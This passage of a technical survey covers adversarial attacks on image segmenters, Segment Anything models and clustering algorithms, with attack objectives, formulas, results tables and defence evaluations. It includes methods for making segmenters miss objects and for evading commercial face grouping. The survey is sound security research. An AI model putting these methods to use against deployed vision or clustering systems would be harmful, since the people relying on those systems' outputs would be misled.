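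Mask2Former at first seemed a little more robust than the others. It predicts whole regions and assigns a class to each, so it has no per-pixel loss. SegPGD and CosPGD need substantial changes to run on it, so the researchers used only PGD. When they doubled the steps from 20 to 40 and cut the perturbation budget to 2, Mask2Former fell to 0.35% mIoU on ADE20K, below a small SegFormer's 3.8%. They concluded that it is "merely harder to attack". Twenty steps are enough to show that an undefended model fails, but not that a model is robust.

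### Stronger attacks in training

If adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses, a better attack should produce a better model. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, follow this idea with an attack called EroSeg. Their starting point was a test in which attacking only the pixels the model was completely sure of had very little effect. EroSeg therefore begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, and raises this threshold at each step t:

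$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two. In the three-pixel example, the attack would start with the pixel at 0.6 and add the one at 0.9 a step later. Segmenters use a pixel's surroundings to help label it, so flipping low-confidence pixels first should weaken the higher-confidence predictions for their neighbours. EroSeg also weights foreground pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

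On ordinary models trained on VOC, EroSeg brought the mIoU below 3% in ten steps and outperformed PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. The table compares DeepLabv3 models from the EroSeg paper, each trained on VOC using one of the attacks with seven steps. The figures are mIoU in per cent. RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries.

| Attack used in training | Clean | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
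|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| PGD | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| SegPGD | 67.9 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| CosPGD | 66.1 | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 | 39.1 | 26.0 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

Among the five training attacks, EroSeg gives the best result in every column, but its benefit is clearest on clean images. Under attack, the choice of training attack changes the results by only two or three points, and SegPGD does no better than plain PGD. Croce and colleagues likewise gained nothing from using their stronger losses in training.

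There is also good reason to doubt that any of these models is robust. Doubling the PGD attack from ten to twenty steps cuts the EroSeg model's remaining accuracy by a third, so the ten-step attack had clearly not converged. The training objective also combines the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, much like the half-clean training that produced no robustness in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. The evaluation included another white-box attack, CW, but it was weaker than PGD here, and the models were not tested with SEA.

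### Attackers with less access

All the results above assume an attacker who knows the model's weights. Croce and colleagues also tested their robust Segmenter, a transformer-based model trained on ADE20K, against perturbations made on other models. With a budget of 12, a perturbation made on an ordinary Segmenter lowered the robust model's pixel accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.3%. One made on an adversarially trained Segmenter that started from an ordinary backbone lowered it to 57.4%, and the white-box attack lowered it to 8.9%. Newer attacks are designed to transfer between segmenters. *FSPGD* (2025), for example, attacks the similarity between internal features instead of the output, and was tested on PSPNet, DeepLabv3, SegFormer and Mask2Former.

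A defence that fails completely against a white-box attacker may still hinder one who sees only labels. DDC-AT and another form of adversarial training helped substantially against SegPAR, the label-only attack from August 2026, on the large images of Cityscapes. Models for smaller images remained vulnerable with the same defences. Song and colleagues, who developed SegPAR, suspect that resolution is part of the reason, because the attacker has many more places to search in a larger image.

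## What changes when a segmenter answers prompts and follows objects through video?

PSPNet and DeepLabv3 assign every pixel a class from a fixed list. Meta's Segment Anything models instead outline whatever the user asks for. With SAM (2023), the user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, without naming it. With SAM 2 (2024), the user can mark an object in the first frame of a video, and the model follows it through the rest. SAM 3 (2025) also accepts a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and finds every matching object.

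An attacker who alters an image usually can't know where the user will click or what they will type. The perturbation therefore has to work for every likely prompt, and in video it has to keep working from frame to frame. The attacker usually wants the segmenter to return an empty mask, just as a vanishing attack makes a detector miss an object.

### How the models use a prompt

In SAM, a large image encoder turns the image into features, a small prompt encoder does the same for the click or box, and a decoder combines the two into a score for each pixel. Pixels with positive scores form the mask. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so SAM can encode an image once and answer many prompts about it.

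SAM 2 adds a memory bank that stores features from recent frames and the prompt from the first frame. It uses both to segment each new frame.

SAM 3 combines a detector, which finds the objects, with a tracker that follows them using memory. Both use the same image encoder. The detector also estimates whether the requested thing is in the image at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, give the final score of candidate object i as

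$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

where σ converts a raw score into a probability, ℓ_i is the candidate's own score and p is the presence score, which all candidates for the phrase share. SAM 3 discards candidates whose final score is below a threshold, 0.5 in their tests. Suppose a bus has a probability of 0.9 and the presence probability is 0.95. The product is 0.86, so SAM 3 keeps the bus. If the presence probability falls to 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the bus disappears, along with every other bus in the picture. This can happen without an attacker. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that a low presence score can block every detection even when another part of the model responds to the concept.

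### From one prompt to all of them

*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first attack on SAM, which worked on one prompt at a time. It used PGD with a budget of 8 to push pixel scores down to −10, ignoring pixels already below that. The new mask's average IoU with the original was 0.05 for the click used to compute the perturbation and 0.42 for a click elsewhere. Computing the perturbation on 100 clicks at once reduced the IoU for other clicks to 0.12, and using 400 reduced it to 0.10.

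Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, left the prompt out altogether. Since every answer depends on the same image features, they changed the image so as to move those features as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the image encoder. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level lowered SAM's mIoU for single clicks from 59.9% to 16.7% on images from ADE20K. In *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) also attacked only the encoder, but had the harder goal of making SAM return a mask that resembles one from another image.

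Croce and Hein then looked for a universal perturbation, which needed a larger budget. A budget of one level had almost no effect, leaving 59.0%. Four levels left 20.1% and eight left 11.2%, not far above the 7.3% left by perturbations computed for each image.

In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) merged the masks from several random prompts into one target, then pushed the scores inside it below zero and those outside it above zero. Their universal perturbation also distorts the image's fine texture. Averaged over four training datasets, it lowered SAM's mIoU on ADE20K from 65.4% to 2.9% for clicks and from 74.6% to 10.2% for boxes. Boxes may be harder to defeat because they mark roughly where the object's edges are.

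### Why memory weakened these attacks

DarkSAM worked much less well on video. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, tested it on two video datasets with a budget of 10. It cut SAM's segmentation performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%.

SAM 2 may resist these attacks because its stored prompt and memory bank both keep directing it to the right object. A DarkSAM perturbation made on the first frame and added to every later frame had little effect, even with a budget of 32. Altering a single frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, because SAM 2 could still use its memory of clean frames. Altering the earlier frames instead corrupted that memory and made segmentation of the current frame noticeably worse.

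Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one universal perturbation to every frame. It combines three objectives:

- Push the scores of the object's pixels towards the background.
- Move the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame.
- Make the features of each attacked frame differ from those of the frame before, so that the memory no longer matches the current picture.

To avoid depending on one prompt, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions during training and places a random prompt in each.

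The smallest SAM 2 model had an average mIoU above 76% on clean data from three video datasets. UAP-SAM2 reduced this to 37.7% for click prompts and 47.8% for box prompts, so the model kept about half of its accuracy for clicks. DarkSAM reduced the average for clicks to 58.8%, and a plain universal version of PGD reduced it to 49.0%.

### AdvPCS

In September 2026, Zhou, Hu and colleagues extended this work to SAM 3 in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. Their attack, AdvPCS, trains one universal perturbation against text, click and box prompts together.

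AdvPCS begins by choosing the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model suggests phrases with a similar meaning. For clicks, the candidates are points to the left, centre and right of the object. For boxes, they are the ordinary box and versions enlarged by 15% and 30%. AdvPCS takes the candidate of each type that makes the detector most confident, on the reasoning that a perturbation that defeats this prompt should also defeat the easier ones.

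The attack then lowers the presence score and the scores of individual candidates towards a probability of 1%. The candidate scores for box prompts count five times as much as the others, because box prompts were the most resistant. Another term keeps the probabilities for the three prompt types close together, so that the perturbation doesn't work mainly against one of them.

To attack the segmenter's memory, AdvPCS compares two runs of the same video, one clean and one attacked. It measures how the stored features change from one frame to the next in each run, and trains the perturbation to make the two changes point in different directions. UAP-SAM2 only makes the features of neighbouring attacked frames less similar, without comparing them with the clean video.

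Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 10 and trained on SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM 3. They trained the video attack on 100 videos of 15 frames each. They tested text prompts on SA-CO, and clicks and boxes on the video datasets YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS. The table gives mIoU in per cent before and after the attack, with clicks and boxes averaged over those three datasets. EfficientSAM3 is a smaller model trained to imitate the Segment Anything models.

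| Model | Text, video | Clicks, video | Boxes, video | Text, images | Clicks, images | Boxes, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68 → 0 | 75 → 7 | 84 → 35 | 88 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 88 → 5 |
| SAM 3.1 | 69 → 1 | 81 → 30 | 86 → 52 | 73 → 1 | 46 → 2 | 85 → 16 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 74 → 13 | 50 → 21 | 50 → 19 | 75 → 11 | 49 → 34 | 67 → 56 |

For text prompts, the average over the three models fell from 70.2% to 4.6% on video and from 78.4% to 4.0% on images. The drop was much smaller for some box prompts. SAM 3.1 fell from 88.9% to 61.1% on DAVIS videos, and EfficientSAM3 fell from 71.0% to 59.4% on YouTube images.

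Zhou and colleagues suggest that text prompts are the most vulnerable because they rely more on the meaning of the image. But the text results come from the dataset used to train the perturbation, while the click and box results come from other datasets, so part of the gap may reflect the data rather than the type of prompt.

### How much does the presence score matter?

A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had published another universal attack on SAM 3, called UCD. With a budget of 8, it lowered the average precision of SAM 3's image masks from 59.4% to 18.7% across five datasets. That result came from targeting the final score, which is the product of the presence score and each candidate's own score. Targeting only the presence score left average precision at 57.3%, and targeting only the candidates' own scores left it at 37.5%.

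The presence-only attack is surprisingly weak, since a presence probability below 0.5 would be enough to discard every candidate. Presumably the attack failed to push it that low on most images. The most important term in UCD's loss was the one that distorts the encoder's features. An older attack on SAM's encoder, adapted to SAM 3, came close to UCD, leaving 21.8%. The shared encoder therefore still seems to be a large part of the vulnerability.

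The two studies differ on how well UAP-SAM2 works. In the AdvPCS tests, it reduced SAM 3's mIoU for text prompts on SA-CO videos to 1.2%, and AdvPCS beat it mainly on clicks and boxes. Averaged over all the video tests, mIoU was 29.8% under UAP-SAM2 and 18.3% under AdvPCS. In Wang and colleagues' tests, UAP-SAM2 barely worked, and average precision remained at 56.8%. They used a smaller budget and a different measure, and trained UAP-SAM2 on 100 images for one pass, compared with 1,500 frames for 15 passes in the AdvPCS study. The shorter training is probably the main reason for the weaker result, in which case their comparison underrates UAP-SAM2.

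### Models that are not open

AdvPCS and UCD both need the weights of an open model. UCD's perturbation, trained on SAM 3, also lowered SAM 3.1's average precision from 45.8% to 13.7%. Zhou and colleagues report that AdvPCS transferred between the three models they tested. But all of these models are closely related and have public weights.

The closest evidence on private models comes from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether an attacker who has only the open SAM can fool a model that someone else has fine-tuned from it on private data. One target segmented organs in CT scans, and its developers had adjusted SAM's encoder and completely retrained its decoder. Perturbations with a budget of 10, computed on the open SAM, lowered the target's Dice score (a measure of overlap similar to IoU) from 81.9% to 5.2%.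 A standard transfer attack lowered it to 40.8%.

Their method adds random noise to the encoder's intermediate features while computing the perturbation, to imitate the unknown changes made by fine-tuning. It also starts from a universal perturbation instead of random noise. In tests on the CT model, the feature noise accounted for most of the improvement. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result secret may therefore gain little protection.

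Attacks transfer less well between models that differ more. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) reports that a basic attack on a small SAM did not transfer well to a larger one, though a version designed for transfer did. When Croce and Hein applied their universal perturbation for SAM to SEEM, a promptable segmenter with a different encoder, most of SEEM's outputs hardly changed. These results do not show that an attack made on an open model would work on an independently developed proprietary segmenter.

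### Distractors

A tracker that follows one runner in a race can fail by losing the runner or by switching to another. The other runners are called distractors. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, November 2026) presents DistractAttack, an attack on SAM 2 that uses them.

The attack runs the tracker on a clean and an attacked copy of the video and collects distractors, which are regions the tracker might follow instead of the target. Some resemble the target, some appear in alternative masks that SAM 2 produced but did not select, and some attract the decoder's attention as the attack takes effect. The attack gives more weight to regions that resemble distractors it has found repeatedly. It then lowers the scores on the target, raises them on the distractors, and makes the target's features more like theirs.

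Gebremedhin and colleagues tested this on 104 sequences of 100 frames, using the large version of SAM 2.1. One version of the attack adds the same perturbation to every frame, with a budget of 8, while the other changes only the first frame, with a budget of 4. They measured tracking quality as the average IoU between the predicted and true boxes.

| Attack | Tracking quality | Wrong place | No object reported |
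|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| UAP-SAM2, every frame | 0.689 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| DistractAttack, every frame | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| UAP-SAM2, first frame | 0.245 | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| DistractAttack, first frame | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

The last two columns give the share of frames in which the target was visible but the tracker marked a region that didn't touch it, or marked nothing. Despite the paper's title, the first-frame attack mostly makes the tracker mark nothing. Distractors still help the attacker. Without the term that raises their scores, tracking quality under this attack was higher, at 0.291.

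Changing one frame does more damage than changing all of them, even though the single-frame attack uses half the budget. One likely reason is that the attacker can tailor the perturbation to that frame. Another is that SAM 2 then compares clean frames with a corrupted reference, whereas a pattern added to every frame alters the reference and the later frames in similar ways.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that first-frame attacks fail on SAM 2, because that test used DarkSAM, which did little to tracking quality here as well, leaving it at 0.803. When Wang and colleagues added their universal perturbation only to the first frame of SAM 3 videos, average precision on the remaining frames fell by just 4 points. A first-frame attack seems to work only if the attacker makes the perturbation for that video and knows which object the user will mark.

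### Defences

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defences and recomputed the attack against each. One, called Robust-SAM, retrains part of the encoder's last block on attacked videos. The other makes SAM 2 rely less on memories from frames where its confidence was low. Together they raised tracking quality from 0.420 to 0.532 against the attack on every frame, but only from 0.076 to 0.133 against the attack on the first frame.

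To defend SAM 3, Wang and colleagues prompted it for the same object in four different wordings and combined the answers. This lowered average precision on clean images from 59.4% to 16.6%, which makes it useless as a defence. Retraining only the layers after the encoder preserved clean accuracy, but average precision fell to 20.8% under the original attack and to 32.3% under a new attack computed against the retrained model. The new attack should have done at least as much damage as the original, because an attacker could reuse the old perturbation. It was therefore poorly optimised, and the model's true robustness is at most 20.8%.

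The AdvPCS study tested only generic defenses, namely distorting the input image and deleting some of the model's weights. Strong distortion lowered SAM 3's mIoU on clean data from about 70% to 40%, while its mIoU under attack stayed below 15%. None of these studies trained the whole image encoder on attacked images, though such training gave ordinary segmenters some real protection in tests by Croce and colleagues.

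## What does it mean to evade a clustering algorithm?

An attacker can only make a clustering algorithm group items differently from how it otherwise would. Nobody has labelled the items, so there is no correct answer to overturn, whereas an evaluator can check a segmenter's mask against the object's true outline.

Evasion is also hard to separate from poisoning. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, point out that clustering has no test phase in which a finished model is applied to new data. An attacker who alters an item therefore changes both the input and the rule that assigns it to a cluster.

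Some systems do keep their clusters and assign new items to them later. "Evading" a clustering algorithm can therefore mean three things:

- With fixed clusters, the attacker alters a new item so that the system assigns it to the wrong one. This is much like evading a classifier.
- In obfuscation, the system computes its clusters with the attacker's items included. The attacker alters those items so that they end up inside another cluster, ideally without disturbing the rest.
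- In spill-over, the attacker alters one item and other, untouched items change cluster.

The term "spill-over" comes from *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019), which gives the example of AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones. If one altered copy makes the tool misplace several other apps, its users may lose confidence in it without knowing what went wrong.

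### Six numbers and two clusters

Suppose k-means has to split the numbers 0, 1, 5, 5.2, 10 and 11 into two groups. The best split has the smallest sum of squared distances between each number and the mean of its group. The table gives that sum for three splits, before and after an attacker changes one number, x, from 5.2 to 6.5.

| Split | x = 5.2 | x = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 5, x} and {10, 11} | 22.18 | 29.69 |
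| {0, 1, 5} and {x, 10, 11} | 33.23 | 25.17 |
| {0, 1} and {5, x, 10, 11} | 30.18 | 24.69 |

Before the change, 5 belongs with 0 and 1. Afterwards the best split puts it with 10 and 11, although nobody has touched it.

If the clusters had been fixed, the same change would not have altered the point's cluster, because 6.5 is still slightly closer to the original centre at 2.8 than to the one at 10.5. The attacker would have had to move the point past the midpoint, 6.65.

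The attack may fail even if the system runs k-means again. Starting from the old centres, the algorithm keeps 6.5 in the lower group, moves that group's centre to 3.125 and stops, because no item is closer to the other group's centre than to its own. It finds the better split only if it starts from different centres. Biggio and colleagues note that this dependence on the starting centres makes it almost impossible to predict reliably how a change in the data will affect k-means.

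### Co-membership distance

An attacker can't measure success by counting wrong labels, since the clusters have no names. Biggio and colleagues instead compare which items share a cluster before and after the attack. Let Y be a table with a row for each item and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the item belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product YYᵀ then has a 1 for every pair of items that share a cluster. If Y′ is the table after the attack, the co-membership distance is

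$$d = \|YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top\|_F$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In the example, 5 and the altered number each part from 0 and 1 and join 10 and 11. That makes eight changed pairs. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the sum is 16 and the distance is 4.

*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) shows that if s of n items move from one of two clusters to the other, the squared distance is 2s(n − s). Here, with n = 6 and s = 2, that is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The distance is largest when half the items have moved. Suppose one cluster holds items 1 to 4 and the other holds only item 5. Moving either two or three items out of the larger cluster gives a squared distance of 12.

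This happens because the clusters have no names. Moving items 2, 3 and 4 leaves item 1 alone and puts the others with item 5. The attacker could have produced the same grouping by swapping items 1 and 5, which moves only two items. Zheng and Li nevertheless count this as a weakness, because they think a bigger change should score higher.

### Bridges between clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen distance gives the final clusters. Biggio and colleagues attacked this algorithm because many security tools use it.

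When the distance between two clusters is measured between their closest members, a single item in the gap can join them. Suppose one cluster holds 0, 1.8 and 3.6 and the other holds 7, 8.8 and 10.6. Neighbours within a cluster are 1.8 apart and the gap between the clusters is 3.4, so a cut at 2 separates them. If the attacker adds an item at 5.3, it is 1.7 from each cluster, and the same cut now puts all seven items in one cluster. Lowering the cut doesn't restore the original clusters, because any cut low enough to separate the new item from them also separates all the other items from each other.

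In the study, the attacker knows the data and the algorithm and can add a limited number of items. For k clusters, the attack considers only k − 1 places for each new item, one in each gap separating the clusters. The slow version runs the clustering again for every candidate place. A faster version assumes that the new item will merge the clusters on either side. A third version replaces yes-or-no cluster membership with probabilities, which helps it identify a wide gap that is worth bridging with several items.

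The table gives results for the version with probabilities, averaged over five runs. "Pieces" is the largest number of final clusters that any one original cluster was split across.

| Data | Original items | Items added | Pieces, random items | Pieces, bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Malware, by network behaviour | 475 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 10 | 1.0 | 33.9 |

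With the digits, adding about two images was enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the test allowed. Adding random images had no effect, because in a space of 784 pixel values they lay far from everything else and each formed its own cluster.

The attack mostly breaks clusters up and rarely mixes them. The final digit clusters were almost pure, so an analyst would notice that the result was useless but wouldn't mistake a 0 for a 6. That suits someone who wants to disable the system more than someone who wants to hide in it. The test also gave the defence an unrealistic advantage because it used whichever cut came closest to the clustering without the attack. A real analyst doesn't know that clustering and would probably do worse.

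### Hiding 3s among 6s

For obfuscation, Biggio and colleagues use a simple rule. The attacker finds the member d of the target cluster that is nearest to the item a, and moves a straight towards it:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(d-a), \qquad \alpha = \min\Big(1, \frac{d_{\max}}{\|d-a\|_2}\Big)$$

Here d_max is the furthest the attacker may move the item. If the nearest member is 8 away and d_max is 4, the item moves halfway to that member.

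They tested this by trying to hide 100 images of the digit 3 in a cluster of 330 images of the digit 6. The data also included 330 images each of 0 and 1. As the limit grew, the 3s first broke into two or three smaller clusters and then joined the 6s. The attack succeeded almost completely at a limit of about 3 to 4, with brightness on a scale of 0 to 1.

When the limit rose above 4, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. At the lower limit, a few altered 3s had formed a bridge between the two groups. At the higher limit, these images moved closer to the 6s and no longer connected them to the other 3s. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could alter only a few images to form a bridge and leave the rest unchanged, but they did not test this.

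They judged that the altered images still looked like 3s, but the changes were large by the standards of research on classifiers. Altering all 784 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 moves an image a distance of only 0.88, about a quarter of what this attack needed.

### One item that moves others

Chhabra and colleagues prove a modest result about spill-over in k-means. The attacker takes an item x from one cluster and moves it to the exact centre of the other. The second centre stays where it was, because adding an item at the mean doesn't change the mean. The first cluster has lost x, so its centre c₁ moves away from x to a new position c₁′:

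$$c_1 - c_1' = \frac{x - c_1}{n_1 - 1}$$

where n₁ is the original number of items in the cluster. The boundary lies midway between the centres, so it moves too, and an item close to it may change sides.

In the six-number example, moving the item at 5.2 to 10.5 lowers the first centre by (5.2 − 2.8)/3 = 0.8, from 2.8 to 2.0. The boundary drops from 6.65 to 6.25. Any item between those two values would switch clusters, but there is none, so no spill-over occurs. The theorem shows that spill-over can happen, but it doesn't guarantee that a given dataset allows it.

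In the practical attack, the attacker picks the item in one cluster closest to the centre of the other, then searches for the change to it that produces the largest co-membership distance. The attacker needs the dataset and the ability to run the clustering on altered versions of it, but doesn't need to know which algorithm the clustering uses. To avoid suspicion, the attacker limits the change to each feature so that the altered item is not an outlier.

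The table shows results for k-means and Ward's method. Like single linkage, Ward's method builds a tree, but it merges the pair of clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. MNIST and UCI Digits are collections of handwritten digits.

| Data | Algorithm | Cluster under attack | Its size | Items that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Digits, 4s and 1s | Ward | 4s | 181 | 24 |
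| UCI Digits, 9s and 8s | Ward | 9s | 164 | 21 |
| MNIST, 4s and 1s | Ward | 4s | 192 | 11 |
| MNIST, 3s and 2s | Ward | 3s | 176 | 2 |
| Wheat kernels | k-means | Rosa variety | 79 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | Grabbing | 209 | 5 |

The k-means counts include the altered item, so only one unaltered wheat kernel and four unaltered hand postures switched clusters. Ward's method was often more vulnerable, probably because it never undoes a merge. Once 20 images have formed a small cluster, they stay together, so a change to a later merge moves them all at once.

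### Searching without a gradient

Like hard-label attacks on classifiers, these attacks have no useful gradient to follow, because the grouping changes abruptly. The spill-over attack instead fits a smooth surface to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the next trial.

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, use a genetic search. It starts from one random perturbation and adds a new one in each round:

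1. Pick an earlier perturbation at random, favouring those that worked well.
2. Mix some of its values into the latest perturbation.
3. Add random noise to a few values and set a few others to zero.
4. Clip the result to the permitted size, run the clustering on the altered data and record how much the grouping changed.

The score also penalises the number of altered values multiplied by the largest change. To save queries, the search only moves values towards the target cluster's centre. Cinà and colleagues prove that the search will find the best perturbation with probability one if it runs for an unlimited number of rounds, but their main tests used 110.

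Cinà and colleagues also compared their search with the spill-over attack, altering one image to attack Ward's method. Some of the spill-over images were impossible because they had pixel values above the maximum. "Clamped" in the table means they cut such values back to the permitted range. The results for their own search are averages over 20 runs.

| MNIST images | Attack | Pixels changed, of 784 | Largest change, of 255 | Images that switched |
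|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 2s | Spill-over | 413 | 147 | 2 |
| 3s and 2s | Genetic, lower limit | 151 | 73 | 12 |
| 3s and 2s | Genetic, same limit | 30 | 145 | 12 |
| 4s and 1s | Spill-over | 152 | 160 | 11 |
| 4s and 1s | Spill-over, clamped | 151 | 132 | 9 |
| 4s and 1s | Genetic, lower limit | 117 | 80 | 9.1 |
| 4s and 1s | Genetic, same limit | 75 | 159 | 12 |

The genetic search changed fewer pixels and usually moved at least as many images. On the UCI digits, it moved 24 images in one test and 21 in the other, in every run and at every noise limit. This fits the idea that Ward's method moves small clusters as blocks. None of these changes is subtle, however, since a pixel that shifts by 73 levels is easy to see.

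When Cinà and colleagues altered many items at once, the agreement between groupings fell steadily as they added more noise. This held for k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups items by their links in a similarity graph. The attack also worked when they computed the perturbation on a different random sample of similar images. But the strongest settings changed up to 60% of a cluster and let pixels take any value, which is more access than most attackers would have.

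A claim of perfect transfer between clustering algorithms has a similar weakness. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) made 25 altered digits for each of four algorithms, and every digit fooled all four. But the noise limit was 40, while the images' pixel values only range from 0 to 16, so an attacker could replace a 4 with a 1, which any algorithm should then group with the 1s.

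### Density-based clustering

DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. An item is a core point if enough other items lie within a set radius, and core points within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Other items within the radius of a core point join its cluster, and the algorithm labels the rest as noise. An attacker can therefore try to merge two clusters, as with single linkage, or to make an item count as noise so that it belongs to no cluster.

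A bridge is probably harder to build in DBSCAN than in single linkage, because one isolated item in a gap isn't a core point. The attacker needs enough items close together to make the gap dense. Still, Cinà and colleagues describe a 2015 attack by Crussell and Kegelmeyer that selects arbitrary DBSCAN clusters and merges them.

A black-box attack normally clusters the whole dataset again in each trial, which is slow for large datasets. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using FISHDBC as a surrogate. FISHDBC approximates HDBSCAN\*, a version of DBSCAN that handles clusters of different densities. It can add items to an existing clustering, so the attack clusters the untouched items once, then adds only the altered ones in each trial.

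Villani and colleagues report that perturbations made on the surrogate also mislead the density-based and hierarchical algorithms they target. When measuring success, they count each noise item as its own cluster. If they counted all noise items as one cluster, the members of a cluster would still seem to be together after an attack turned them all into noise.

### Normalised mutual information

Many studies use normalised mutual information (NMI) instead of the co-membership distance. It measures how much one grouping, U, reveals about another, V:

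$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)}{\tfrac12\,[H(U)+H(V)]}, \qquad I(U;V)=\sum_{u,v}p_{uv}\log_2\frac{p_{uv}}{p_u\,p_v}$$

Here p_u and p_v are the shares of items in group u of U and group v of V, and p_uv is the share in both. H is the entropy, the average information gained by learning which group an item is in. Some versions divide by the geometric mean of the entropies instead. NMI is 1 if the groupings are identical apart from their names, and 0 if knowing an item's group in one gives no information about its group in the other.

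In the six-number example, two items stay in the lower group, two stay in the upper group, and two switch. The mutual information is 0.252 bits and each grouping has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so NMI is 0.27.

Even this low value overstates the agreement, since two random groupings of six items usually share some information by chance. Cinà et al. and Villani et al. use adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the amount expected by chance from both the numerator and denominator. For groups of these sizes, that amount is 0.185 bits, which gives an AMI of 0.09.

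### Deep clustering

Deep clustering models use a neural network, trained without labels, to sort images into clusters. After training, the network stays fixed and gives each new image a probability for every cluster, so changing an image to alter its cluster is evasion in the ordinary sense.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, trained a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation for any image it receives. Because there are no labels to define a wrong answer, they trained the generator to move the cluster probabilities as far as possible from those of the clean image. A limit on the noise and a third network, trained to detect altered images, keep the result looking natural.

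The table shows the NMI between the models' clusters and the true classes before and after the attack. The models were not given the true classes. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are collections of small photographs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.70 → 0.22 |
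| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.14 |
| RUC (trained to resist attacks) | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.25 |

After the attack, the models put most images into a few clusters. SPICE, for example, put most STL-10 images in the cat cluster.

Chhabra and colleagues describe the number of queries as minimal, but they count a batch of 256 images as one query. Training a generator took at least 2,000 batches, or over half a million image evaluations. The trained generator can then perturb new images of the same kind without further queries.

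The study tried two defences. One was RUC, an addition to SCAN that includes attacked images in training. Defeating it generally took more noise than defeating the other models, but the attack still cut its NMI by more than half on every dataset. RUC's training used attacks made for classifiers, not for clustering models.

The other defence, an anomaly detector called SSD, checked images before they reached the clustering model. Chhabra and colleagues perturbed about half of 8,000 images, chosen at random, and repeated the test 100 times. SSD caught 12% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on STL-10. The attack was not designed to get past SSD, so an adaptive attacker might evade it even more often.

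### Face++

Face++ is a commercial service that groups photographs of the same person. It returns only the groups, without probabilities, so Chhabra and colleagues trained a CC model as a surrogate and used it to generate their perturbations. They uploaded ten photographs of each of the 28 people in a public collection. Averaged over ten random selections, NMI was about 0.97 for the clean photographs and 0.62 for the altered ones.

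Sorting the 280 photographs at random into 28 groups of ten would still give an NMI of about 0.37 on average, so an NMI of 0.62 means the attack moved Face++ more than halfway from nearly perfect grouping to chance. The exact chance level depends on the sizes of the groups.

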